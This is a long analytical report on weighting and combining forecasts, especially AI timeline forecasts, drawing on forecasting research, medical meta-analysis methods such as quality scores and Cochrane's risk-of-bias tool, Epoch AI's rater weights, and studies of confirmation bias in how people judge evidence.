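*Wisdom of the Crowd vs the Best of the Best of the Best*, by a Metaculus employee, compared small crowds of top forecasters with the full crowd and with Metaculus's performance-weighted prediction. It covered up to 1,033 yes-or-no questions and ranked forecasters by the internal reputation score that Metaculus used for its weights. A crowd of the top 5 to 30 forecasters never clearly beat the full crowd, and it was worse on average on questions with at least 100 forecasters. The performance-weighted prediction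 beat both the small crowds and the full crowd in most comparisons.

Removing only the 5 to 30 people with the lowest reputations also made the crowd's forecasts slightly worse. One likely reason is that Metaculus gave newcomers a reputation just below average, so the rule may have removed new people instead of bad forecasters. The full crowd also benefited, regardless of skill, from updating more often, because Metaculus scored forecasts over a question's whole lifetime. Ten excellent forecasters may leave their forecasts unchanged for months. Someone who combines AI timelines published at different times faces the same problem of outdated estimates, and may gain more from weighting by date than by reputation.

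### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A plain average often beats weights estimated from past data, which forecasting researchers call the forecast combination puzzle. In theory, the best weights are at least as good as equal ones, since equal weights are one of the options. The plain average often wins mostly because the aggregator has to estimate the weights, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the weighting improves it.

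Suppose two forecasters are equally good, with independent, unbiased, normally distributed errors that have a variance of 1. Their plain average has a variance of 0.5. An aggregator who doesn't know they are equally good weights each one by the inverse of their average squared error on five scored questions. One forecaster happens to have an average squared error of 0.5 and the other 1.5, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted average has a variance of 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, which is 25% higher than the plain average's.

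Such luck isn't rare. With five questions, one of two equal forecasters will look at least three times as good as the other about a quarter of the time. Averaged over all possible records of n questions, the variance of the weighted pool is

V = ½ × (1 + 1 / (n + 1))

so estimating the weights makes the pool 50% worse than a plain average with one question, 17% worse with five and 5% worse with twenty. The loss never quite disappears, because the best the aggregator can do here is to rediscover equal weights.

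When judges do differ in skill, the same noise can hide the difference. Huang and colleagues simulated two judges whose errors had standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.2. The best weights, 0.86 and 0.14, give the combined estimate a variance of 0.91, compared with 1.45 for equal weights. But when the researchers generated only ten judgments from each judge and tested whether these justified abandoning equal weights, the p-value was 0.34, so an aggregator who followed the test would have kept equal weights.

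They also ran the test on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters to see how much data is enough. For inflation, about 32 judgments per forecaster were usually enough to trust the estimated best weights, and contribution weights needed fewer. For unemployment, the best weights needed about 48 and contribution weights about 40. These forecasters predicted the same few quantities repeatedly, whereas the AI sources in a typical pool have far fewer scored questions, and those questions measure different things.

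Their simulations with five judges are also a reason for caution about cross-validation, which holds back some questions to test the weights. With 32 judgments per person, cross-validation wrongly chose the weighted average in about 20% of the cases where the plain average was better. Huang and colleagues' own test made this mistake in about 8% of those cases, but it also missed more of the cases where weights would have helped. Classical-model studies have about ten calibration questions each, so cross-validation within a single study is weak evidence, and Colson and Cooke's case depends on the pattern across many studies.

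### Two fields that faced the same choice

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected short-term forecasts of cases and deaths from many research teams. New results came in every week, which should have suited performance weighting. The Hub's researchers compared weights based on the teams' recent accuracy with an equally weighted median and judged the median a good default. The teams' relative accuracy changed over time, and individual forecasts sometimes didn't match the reported data at all. Weights could help when some teams had a stable record of doing well.

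Climate projections are closer to AI forecasts, since the outcomes lie decades away. Researchers can check how well a climate model reproduces the past, but they don't know how much that reveals about its projections for 2100. Andreas Weigel, Reto Knutti and colleagues studied the problem in 2010 with a simple mathematical model of such projections. The best weights could reduce errors more than equal weights did, but finding them would require knowing each model's skill, the errors that all the models share, and the amount of unpredictable variation. Weights based on wrong estimates of these did worse on average than equal weights, and the possible loss could exceed the possible gain.

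As an exception, they accepted that researchers could drop models known to lack a mechanism that any meaningful projection needs. This depends on knowing how the model works, so it doesn't require a record of scored forecasts. An aggregator could, for example, exclude an AI timeline model that has no limit on how much computing power companies can afford.

### A head-to-head

Which rule does best depends on how bad a doubtful source is and how many of its forecasts have resolved. Suppose an aggregator already has three sources whose errors have a variance of 1. A fourth source is doubtful, and its typical error is 1, 1.5, 2 or 3 times that of the others. All errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed. The aggregator measures the fourth source's average squared error on 5 or 20 scored questions, then follows one of four rules:

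- Give all four sources equal weight.
- Exclude the fourth source if its measured error is above 2.33, the limit at which full weight stops helping a pool of three, and otherwise give it full weight.
- Weight the fourth source by the inverse of its measured error.
- Do the same, but never give it more weight than each of the others.

The table shows the variance of the pooled error, so lower is better. Excluding the fourth source without looking at its record always gives a variance of 0.33.

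| Typical error of the fourth source | Scored questions | Equal weights | Exclude if the record is poor | Weight by record | Weight by record, with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
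| 3 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

If the fourth source is as good as the others, weighting by a short record does the most damage, because a few lucky forecasts can give that source too much influence. If its typical error is 1.5 times as large as theirs, five questions aren't enough to make any of the first three rules better than the others. Once its typical error is about twice as large or more, equal weighting is clearly the worst choice, and a record of five questions is enough to avoid most of the damage.

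The cap works because giving a good source too little weight does much less harm than giving a bad source too much. Underweighting a good source wastes some of its information, but the three other sources still limit the error. If a bad source gets most of the weight after a lucky run, the others have too little weight to correct the estimate. Capped weights do at least as well as the other rules in every row, but their advantage is very small once the source has 20 scored questions.

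Without scored questions on the relevant subject, the aggregator can't use the last three rules. The remaining options are to weight all sources equally or to exclude a source based on judgment. In this example, exclusion is better only if the source's typical error is more than about 1.5 times that of the others.

The table also assumes independent errors, which favours keeping the source. If all four sources rely on the same METR measurements, their errors are probably correlated, so the fourth source may deserve less weight than the table suggests, or none.

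## What medical meta-analysis found about exclusion and quality scores

Medical reviewers cannot check a clinical trial's result against the drug's true effect, because nobody knows it. They judge each trial by how the researchers ran it, and over about fifty years they have tried most of the ways that someone combining estimates might use such judgments.

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies of the same question, usually as a weighted average. Meta-analyses commonly weight each study by 1 divided by its variance, so larger studies count for more (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, 2026). Independent, unbiased forecasts can be weighted the same way.

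Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points. Trial A is sound but small, with a standard error of 2 points. Trial B is larger, with a standard error of 1, but its staff knew which patients got the drug, and this inflates the measured effect by 3 points. Inverse-variance weighting gives the trials weights proportional to 1/4 and 1, or 20% and 80%, so the pooled effect is on average 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4 points. B's standard error doesn't include this bias, so the worse trial gets most of the weight.

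### All the studies, or only the best ones

In 1977 the psychologists Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass combined nearly 400 controlled studies of psychotherapy of varying quality and concluded that the typical client was better off afterward than 75% of untreated people. Glass wanted reviewers to include every study, record how well each was done, and check whether the weaker ones gave different results. "An Exercise in Mega-Silliness", a 1978 reply by Hans Eysenck, a long-standing critic of psychotherapy research, argued that pooling bad studies produces bad conclusions. In 1986 the education researcher Robert Slavin proposed using only the best evidence available on each question, so a weak study could be essential on one topic but irrelevant on another that had better studies.

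Glass's check often misses a harmful bias. In the blood pressure example, the two trials differ by 3 points on average, with a standard error of √(4 + 1), or about 2.2 points. A difference of 1.3 standard errors isn't statistically significant, so a reviewer would probably conclude that B's flaw didn't matter.

For two trials weighted by precision, excluding the flawed one reduces the expected squared error if

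b² > v₁ + v₂

where b is the bias and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two trials. In words, exclusion is better once the bias is larger than one standard error of the difference between the trials. A significance test usually requires a difference of about two standard errors. Biases between one and two standard errors are therefore large enough to justify exclusion but will usually escape the test. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, a chapter of an earlier handbook from the medical review organisation Cochrane, warn reviewers not to treat a non-significant difference as evidence that there is no bias.

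Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing weak and strong trials across many meta-analyses at once. One much-studied flaw is poor concealment, which lets the staff who enrol patients find out which treatment the next patient will get, so they can steer healthier patients towards the new drug. The table shows how much this flaw exaggerated the benefit of treatment, measured by the odds ratio (the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it). The figures come from Higgins and colleagues.

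| Evidence | Trials compared with well-concealed ones | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Schulz and colleagues, 1995 | Poor concealment | 41% |
| The same | Unclear concealment | 30% |
| Seven studies combined, 2007 | Poor or unclear | 18% |
| The BRANDO project, 146 meta-analyses, 2012 | Poor or unclear | 7% |

The estimated exaggeration shrank as the evidence grew, so a penalty based on the 1995 figure would have been several times too large. It also varied with what the trials measured. In the BRANDO data, it was about 15% for outcomes that involve judgment, such as pain, and about 3% for objective ones. *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002), a separate analysis of 276 trials, found no link between treatment effects and either concealment or double blinding, according to *Quality of studies included*, a researcher's review of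 this literature.

Excluding studies can leave an unbiased estimate that is too imprecise to be useful. Higgins and colleagues also describe every threshold for exclusion as arbitrary, because studies can lie anywhere between free of bias and certainly biased. For a long time, reviewers got little consistent advice. *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias* found that only 28 of Cochrane's review groups (56%) gave specific advice on how to use quality in the analysis. The most common suggestions were to exclude studies below a threshold, compare subgroups, and repeat the analysis without the weak studies.

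### Multiplying the weights by a quality score

Weighting studies by a quality score seems to avoid the arbitrary threshold that exclusion requires. Reviewers give a study points for features such as random assignment or a clear account of patients who dropped out, add up the points, and multiply the study's usual weight by the total. By 1995 researchers had published at least 25 scales for this purpose. Many included items that have little to do with bias, such as whether the researchers had calculated in advance how many patients they needed.

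In 1999 Peter Jüni and colleagues tested whether the choice of quality scale matters. They took 17 trials that compared two kinds of heparin, a blood thinner, for preventing clots after surgery. These trials were a good test because two earlier meta-analyses of the drugs had reached contrasting conclusions. Jüni's team rated every trial on all 25 scales and, for each scale, pooled the high-quality and low-quality trials separately.

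| Number of scales | Trials rated high-quality | Trials rated low-quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No significant advantage for the newer heparin | Significant advantage |
| 7 | Significant advantage | No significant advantage |
| 12 | Similar to the low-quality trials | Similar to the high-quality trials |

In the trials rated high-quality, the risk of a clot with the newer drug was between 0.63 and 0.90 times the risk with the older one, depending on which published scale was used to rate quality. A reviewer who included only high-quality trials could therefore have reported a 37% or a 10% reduction in clots without cheating.

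The total scores had no significant relationship with the trials' results, but trials in which the people checking for clots knew which drug a patient had received exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35% on average. The confidence interval ran from 1% to 57%, so this finding is fragile too. Still, it suggests that total scores fail because they combine one feature that may matter with many that don't, and the scale's designer decides how much each counts. In 1994, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland called quality scoring perhaps "the most insidious form of subjectivity masquerading as objectivity", in a passage quoted in the University of Bristol's *Investigating and dealing with bias*.

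Greenland and O'Rourke (2001) argued in *On the bias produced by quality scores in meta-analysis* that even a perfect scale wouldn't solve the problem. In the blood pressure example, suppose everyone agrees that trial A deserves a score of 1 and trial B a score of 0.5. The weights are then proportional to 0.25 and 0.5, or one third and two thirds, and the pooled effect is on average 5 + 2/3 × 3 = 7 points. Halving the flawed trial's weight removes only 0.4 of the 2.4 points of error.

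If both trials had a hundred times as many patients, the random error would almost vanish, but the pooled effect would still average 7 points, so the reviewer would report a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong number.

Greenland and O'Rourke allowed one justification for quality weights, that they might reduce variance by more than enough to make up for the bias. They thought reviewers should test this against proper statistical models of bias. They preferred to record each quality feature separately and use regression to estimate how the results change with it. This works with a few dozen studies, but five to ten AI estimates are too few to estimate the effect of even one feature.

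### Moving the weight to better studies

Many reviewers had stopped relying on precision alone before anyone proposed quality weights. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the studies estimate different but related effects, and it adds the same extra variance to each study. In the blood pressure example, adding 4 to each trial's variance changes the weights from 20% and 80% to 38% and 62%. The weights become more even, but they still depend on the trials' size and not on their quality.

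Doi and Thalib (2008), in *A quality-effects model for meta-analysis*, proposed using measured differences in quality instead. Each study keeps a share of its precision weight equal to its quality score, and the simplest version splits the weight it loses equally among the other studies.

| Trial | Precision weight | Quality score | Weight lost | Weight gained | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
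| 1 | 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 11 | 61 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.4 | 18 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 25 |

Multiplying the weights by the scores would have given 64, 15 and 21, so the main difference is that a small, good study gains more. The difference can be much larger with fewer studies. In the blood pressure example, half of trial B's 80% weight would move to trial A, leaving A with 60% and B with 40%. The average pooled effect would be 6.2 points, closer to the truth than 7 but still wrong.

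Greenland and O'Rourke's objection applies here as well, because the result is still a weighted average that includes a biased study. Doi replied that earlier critics had expected quality scores to track the size and direction of bias, which scores don't have to do if they are only used to redistribute weight. This is partly right, because a reviewer can believe that B is worse than A without knowing how wrong B is, and shifting weight to A then usually reduces the error.

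But the size of the shift still depends on the score. If a reviewer had given B a score of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the average pooled effect would have been 7.2 points instead of 6.2, and Jüni's experiment shows that two published scales can easily disagree by that much. In 2020, Jennifer Stone and colleagues compared several methods of adjusting for bias and favoured the quality-effects model, but Doi was one of those colleagues.

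### Correcting the estimate itself

A reviewer who thinks that a study exaggerates can also subtract the expected exaggeration. Suppose a study has an estimate y with variance v, and the reviewer believes that its bias is about m, give or take a standard deviation of s. The corrected study has

estimate = y − m, and variance = v + s²

and the reviewer then weights it by its new variance. The correction m deals with the expected bias, and the reviewer's uncertainty about it, s, lowers the weight. No separate quality score is needed.

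*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) examined eight comparative studies used in an appraisal of an antenatal treatment for Britain's National Health Service. Only one of the studies had assigned patients at random, and many of the others compared treated women with women from earlier years. The researchers asked experts for their opinions about the bias in each study due to lack of rigour, such as missing randomisation, and lack of relevance, such as a different dose or population from the one in the appraisal.

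The experts' corrections moved the combined estimate about 10% further from "no effect" and almost tripled its variance, so the confidence interval became about 1.7 times as wide. The estimated effect grew even though reviewers tend to assume that weak studies exaggerate. According to these experts, simply shrinking the weak studies' results would have moved them in the wrong direction.

Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009), in *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors*, estimated the size of the bias from collections of earlier meta-analyses instead. They found a limit to how much flawed studies can contribute, no matter how many there are. Suppose the average bias of trials with a certain flaw is known with a standard error of 1 blood pressure point, and the biases of individual trials vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2 points.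 Even with a hundred enormous trials of this kind, the combined standard error is √(1 + 4/100), or just over 1 point, because all of them share the uncertainty about the average bias.

Adding the hundred flawed trials reduces the combined standard error only from 0.5 to 0.45 if the sound trials alone have a standard error of 0.5, but from 2 to 0.9 if they have a standard error of 2. Flawed studies are therefore worth including mainly when good evidence is scarce, as Welton and colleagues also concluded.

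Corrections for bias based on data from past trials may disagree with those based on experts' opinions. Rhodes, Turner and colleagues set out to compare the two methods in *Agreement between data-based and opinion-based predictions of biases affecting randomised trials*. In *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, they worked on combining them, so that data on past trials would inform experts' opinions about a particular trial.

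The table compares all these methods on the blood pressure example. It gives the typical error of the pooled estimate, in points, for three possible effects of trial B's flaw. Both quality methods give B a score of 0.5. The fifth method widens B's variance to allow for a bias of unknown direction (m = 0, s = 3), and the sixth subtracts an expected exaggeration (m = 3, s = 1.5).

| Method | Weight of B | Flaw adds 3 points | Flaw adds 1 point | Flaw subtracts 3 points |
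|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision weights only | 80% | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Precision times quality score | 67% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Quality-effects model | 40% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Exclude B | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Widen B's variance | 29% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Subtract the expected bias | 55% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Subtracting the bias is by far the best method if the reviewer is right about it and by far the worst if the bias has the opposite sign. Widening the variance is never much better than the other methods, but it does reasonably well in every column. Exclusion is safe but discards useful information here, since A alone has a standard error of 2. These rankings depend on the invented numbers, but the risk of correcting in the wrong direction does not depend on them.

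### What Cochrane reviewers do now

Cochrane has largely abandoned quality scores. *The Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials* lists seven principles behind the tool, the first of which is to avoid quality scales. The 2017 handbook chapter by Higgins and colleagues also advises reviewers not to weight studies directly by validity, because there is no empirical basis for deciding how much each flaw should count. They accept that weak studies should in principle get less weight, but at the time they thought the statistical methods for correcting bias weren't ready for general use.

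The current tool, described in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), divides bias into five domains: randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and the choice of which result to report. Reviewers answer fairly factual questions about each domain, and an algorithm uses the answers to propose a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Reviewers can override this rating if they explain why. The overall rating is normally as bad as the worst domain's, so excellent randomisation can't offset missing data the way it could under a points system.

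The rating applies to a single result, so two results from the same trial may get different ratings. For example, if patients know which treatment they got, that may distort their reports of pain but will hardly affect their death rate. Reviewers can also record which way they think the bias goes, but under the guidance they should not guess without a clear reason.

Cochrane requires at least two people to rate each study independently and to agree beforehand on how they will settle disagreements, but this doesn't guarantee consistent ratings. *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies*, by Boutron, Page and colleagues, cites a 2013 test of the previous tool in which Hartling and colleagues found low reliability between individual reviewers and between pairs who had reached a consensus. Judging each domain separately therefore doesn't remove subjectivity, but it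 lets readers see where it enters.

Reviewers can't always get better information by asking the researchers. In a survey of 104 people who had run trials described as double-blind, 43% said that the data analysts hadn't known which patients got which treatment. Only 3% of the corresponding articles reported this. Higgins and colleagues recommend open questions, such as asking a researcher to describe the blinding, because a yes-or-no question invites a flattering answer.

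Cochrane considers it highly desirable to pool only studies at low risk of bias or to report separate results for each level of risk. Boutron and colleagues recommend that reviewers who restrict the pool also show how the conclusions change when the high-risk studies are included. The 2017 chapter discourages pooling everything and then discussing the flaws in the text, because such warnings tend to be left out of the abstract and conclusions, so readers see the combined result without learning that flawed studies contributed to it.

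### What carries over to AI forecasts

A points system would be as arbitrary for forecasts as it was for heparin trials. Suppose a survey of AI researchers gives 2045 for some milestone and a forecasting platform gives 2031. A rubric that rewards expertise and careful sampling might give the survey 8 points and the platform 4, while one that rewards recent forecasts and a track record of scored predictions might give them 3 and 9. Both rubrics look reasonable, but weighting by points gives 2040 under the first and between 2034 and 2035 under the second.

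Judging each weakness separately works better than giving each source a single quality score, and most of Cochrane's risk-of-bias domains have a counterpart in forecasting. The examples are weaknesses that came up when making the estimates comparable.

| Domain for a trial | Counterpart for a forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | How people came to take part | The Harvard audience chose to attend an event on AI risk |
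| Missing data | Who didn't answer | About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 |
| Measurement of the outcome | Question wording and answer format | Median extinction risk of 5% as a percentage, 1 in 15 million as odds |
| Choice of reported result | Which of several figures became the headline | 2047 for all tasks, although the same survey gave 2116 for all occupations |

Rating a particular result instead of the whole source also makes sense for forecasts, since someone who is good at predicting when technical milestones will be reached may not be good at estimating the risk of catastrophe. Cochrane asks reviewers to consider, separately from the five domains, how financial conflicts of interest might have affected a trial's design or results. For a company leader's forecast, the equivalent would be to note the commercial interest and then look for signs that it distorted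 the forecast.

The worst-domain rule doesn't transfer well to AI estimates, because almost every source has at least one serious weakness, such as self-selected volunteers, a low response rate or an unexplained number. An aggregator who applied the rule strictly and kept only sources with a low risk of bias would probably have none left. Higgins and colleagues write that if all the studies have the same risk of bias, the only feasible option is to pool them all, describe their flaws, and lower the stated confidence in the result. Slavin's rule, which compares studies with the best available ones, is a more practical guide to excluding AI sources than an absolute standard.

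Precision weights carry over even less well to AI forecasts. A trial's standard error measures how far chance may have moved its estimate from the true effect, but a survey's measures how far its average may be from the average opinion of the group it sampled. That opinion can be wrong by decades however many people answer. Suppose individual dates in both sources have a standard deviation of 10 years. The average of 1,900 platform forecasters then has a variance of 0.05, and the average of 111 survey respondents has a variance of 0.90. Precision weighting would give the platform about 94% of the weight only because it has more forecasters.

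The random-effects formula gives a more sensible answer. If the group averages also differ for reasons other than sampling, with a standard deviation of 5 years, the formula adds 25 to each source's variance, and the weights become 51% and 49%. This is an argument from medical statistics for weighting surveys of very different sizes roughly equally, as long as disagreement between sources is much larger than sampling error.

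Medical trials usually enrol different patients, so their chance errors are independent, whereas AI forecasters share much of their evidence and therefore their errors. Sound trials can also be used to estimate how far flawed ones are off on average. AI surveys can't be checked this way because no survey design is known to give unbiased dates for AGI.

For the same reason, the direction of the bias is much harder to establish. Medical researchers could compare hundreds of weak and strong trials and learn that poor concealment usually exaggerates the benefit. In AI forecasting, the groups in Todd's comparison erred in opposite directions, and the Metaculus tournament's forecasters erred in different directions on different topics. An aggregator who adds five years to every company leader's date could be making the error in the last column of the blood pressure table.

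Widening a source's variance allows for bias without assuming which direction it runs. Suppose two AI timeline sources each have a random error with a standard deviation of 4 years. The aggregator thinks the better one could be biased by about 2 years either way and the weaker one by about 6. Their total variances are 16 + 4 = 20 and 16 + 36 = 52, so the weaker source should get 20/52, or about two-fifths, of the better one's weight. If the aggregator doubts the 6 and tries 12, that share falls to an eighth. Both figures are guesses, but they are in years, so a critic can dispute them directly, and the aggregator can publish the result under each.

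## How the aggregator's own views enter the weights

To widen a weak source's variance, someone has to guess how biased the source is, and that person usually already has an opinion about AI. Aggregators seldom publish enough detail for readers to see how much that opinion changed the result. *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) is an exception. It lists the weights that each of eight raters at Epoch AI gave to ten published forecasts. The forecasts are out of date (Metaculus users then expected AGI in 2039 and now expect it in 2030), but anyone can still redo the calculation with one rater's weights in place of the average.

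### Eight raters and ten forecasts

The forecasts concern AGI or transformative AI, which roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Five come from explicit models and five from people's judgment. The raters estimated how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each forecaster who relied on judgment was to be well calibrated on this problem. Epoch AI then rescaled each rater's answers to add up to one and averaged them across the team.

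| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: bio anchors | 47% | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 |
| Model: semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 |
| Model: phase transitions | 8% | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Model: insights | 8% | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Model: whole brain emulation | 25% | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 |
| Judgment: Samotsvety | 60% | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
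| Judgment: Metaculus | 63% | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| Judgment: Ajeya Cotra | 60% | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.47 |
| Judgment: Holden Karnofsky | 44% | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| Judgment: AI Impacts survey of 2022 | 40% | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.18 |

Ajeya Cotra's bio anchors model estimates how much computing power AI needs by comparison with brains and evolution. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors treat AI research as a series of failed attempts and estimate how likely the next ones are to succeed. The last three models extrapolate from earlier jumps in economic growth, past discoveries in AI, and progress towards simulating a whole human brain.

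Epoch AI combined the models with a linear pool, because they start from conflicting assumptions, and combined the judgments with the geometric mean of odds. The published chance by 2050 was 27% from the models and 57% from the judgments. The next table repeats the calculation with each rater's own weights. Epoch AI published only the last row, and the other rows were calculated for this report from Epoch AI's rounded figures. For rater 5, the combined figure from the models is 0.14 × 47 + 0.43 × 11 + 0.07 × 8 + 0.07 × 25 + 0.29 × 8, or about 16%.

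| Whose weights | Weight on bio anchors | Models, chance by 2050 | Judgments, chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.76 | 38% | 58% |
| Rater 2 | 0.42 | 26% | 59% |
| Rater 3 | 0.83 | 41% | 58% |
| Rater 4 | 0.40 | 25% | 56% |
| Rater 5 | 0.14 | 16% | 59% |
| Rater 6 | 0.68 | 35% | 54% |
| Rater 7 | 0.49 | 28% | 57% |
| Rater 8 | 0.46 | 28% | 57% |
| Equal weights | 0.20 | 20% | 53% |
| Published average | 0.50 | 27% | 57% |

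The new figures can be off by a point or two. Applying the average weights to the rounded figures gives 29% for the models, not 27%, because Epoch AI combined fitted curves.

The models' pooled estimate ranges from 16% to 41% depending on whose weights are used, while the judgments' pooled estimate stays between 54% and 59%. The raters disagreed about the judgments too, and one gave Cotra's forecast nine times as much weight as another did. But all five judgments lie between 40% and 63%, so no set of weights can move their pooled estimate outside that range. The models' estimates run from 8% to 47%, which leaves more room for the weights to change the result. An aggregator can therefore see how much the weights can matter before choosing them, by checking how far apart the estimates are.

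Most of the difference between raters comes from the weight they gave bio anchors. Seven of the eight gave it more than an equal share, so equal weighting produces a lower estimate than every rater's weights except rater 5's.

Two raters also gave weights of zero, rater 1 to the insights model and rater 3 to both that model and whole brain emulation. These exclusions had little effect. If rater 3 had given each model a weight of 0.05 and rescaled the rest, their estimate would have been 39% instead of 41%. Both models also stayed in the published pool because it averaged across the team.

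We can't tell from the weights whether raters favored Cotra's bio anchors model because it was well built or because its answer was close to their own. Epoch AI noticed that raters who gave the model a high weight tended to do the same for Cotra's personal forecast. The correlation is about 0.6 across the eight raters, which could be chance with so few people. Either respect for her reasoning or a preference for her dates would produce that pattern. Epoch AI also links the high weights for Samotsvety and Metaculus to most raters knowing and trusting their forecasting, but being familiar with a source doesn't establish its quality.

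### What the inclusion rule cost

Before anyone assigned a weight, Epoch AI chose to include only forecasts that came with a fairly detailed explanation and were easy to summarise as probabilities. This left out Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, which had less explanation, and David Roodman's well-known study of long-run economic growth, which gave no explicit forecast.

A rule like this lets readers check the definition behind an explained forecast, and an aggregator can apply it without looking at the date. But how easily a forecast can be summarized has nothing to do with its accuracy, and the rule gave an odd result for one forecast that did qualify. Karnofsky had written that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Epoch AI fitted a curve to his figures for 2060 and 2100 and ignored the one for 2036, and the curve gives him a 24% chance by 2030. Epoch AI warned readers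 that the curve misses important aspects of his beliefs. The pool therefore includes a near-term figure that Karnofsky never gave, but leaves out the view of someone who thought about the near term in detail.

Kokotajlo's strong record on technical questions makes his omission look like a significant loss now, though nobody could have known in January 2023 how his forecasts would fare. The effect of including him would have depended on the probability he gave and the weight he received. If, for illustration, he had put the chance by 2030 at 80% and received a sixth of the weight, the judgment-based estimate for 2030 would have risen from 25% to 34%. His forecast would have changed the 2050 estimate less, because the other forecasters already gave fairly high probabilities for that year.

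An aggregator who is unsure about an unexplained forecast could include it at a low weight. With a weight of 0.08, the same as the AI Impacts survey, the 2030 estimate would have been 29%. Excluding the forecast saved the raters from judging something they couldn't examine, but it also removed an unusual opinion. People far from the consensus may also have had less reason to write for an audience that wanted a tidy distribution.

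### People give better marks to evidence they agree with

Several experiments show that a result can change how people rate the method behind it. In an early example, *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 reviewers to assess a short manuscript about whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their interest in it. They reviewed for a journal devoted to changing behaviour through rewards, so they presumably didn't want the answer to be yes. The introduction and methods were the same for everyone, but Mahoney randomly varied the results and showed one group none. He received 67 reviews.

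| Results in the manuscript | Average score for methods, 0 to 6 | Reviewers who spotted an error in the number of children |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the reviewers' presumed view | 4.2 | 25% |
| Contradicted it | 2.4 | 71% |
| Withheld | 3.4 | 36% |

The error was accidental. The manuscript described dividing eight children into three equal groups, which is impossible, and the results section gave data for twelve. The group without results therefore had one fewer clue, so its 36% isn't quite comparable with the others. The experiment was also small, and the confidence interval for the difference in method scores runs from 0.3 to 3.8 points.

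Reviewers who disliked a paper's results looked harder and found a real error that others had missed. Aggregators can introduce the same bias even if every flaw they record is real. Suppose two AI surveys have ten flaws each, and an aggregator finds 71% of the flaws in the survey whose results it dislikes and 25% in the one whose results it likes. Its notes will list about seven flaws for the first survey and two or three for the second. A rule that drops any source with more than five known flaws would then exclude the first survey, even though the two are equally good.

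In the best-known experiment, in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper chose 48 Stanford students with strong views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they don't. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. Students rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of capital punishment rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points higher than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower.

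Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online in 2014 with 118 people, using the same wording and procedure. They found gaps of 3.2 points for supporters and 2.8 points for opponents, so the bias in the ratings replicates well.

Lord and his colleagues also reported that both sides became more extreme after reading the mixed evidence, but later work has not supported this finding. They gave everyone the same mixture of studies, so they had no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. People can rate a study as poor and still learn from it. But when an aggregator turns quality ratings into weights, a low rating directly reduces how much the study counts.

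Suppose two equally good surveys give 2035 and 2055, and an aggregator weights them by Mahoney's average scores. An aggregator who prefers the early date would give them weights of 4.2 and 2.4 and get about 2042, while one who prefers the late date would reverse the weights and get about 2048.

Scientists' own views can also affect how they judge a study's quality. In 1993 Jonathan Koehler sent a description of an invented experiment on extrasensory perception to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. He varied the experiment's quality and its result. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post that summarises the study, both groups gave better ratings to experiments that matched their beliefs. The tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, though only marginally significant. The written comments were less affected, and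 high-quality experiments didn't attract significantly fewer negative remarks than low-quality ones.

The effect is probably largest among people like Koehler's subjects, who came from two hostile camps. In a review of this literature, *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, MacCoun (1998) concludes that biased ratings are robust among people with extreme attitudes but hard to reproduce among moderates. Many people who combine AI forecasts are closer to Koehler's subjects than to moderates.

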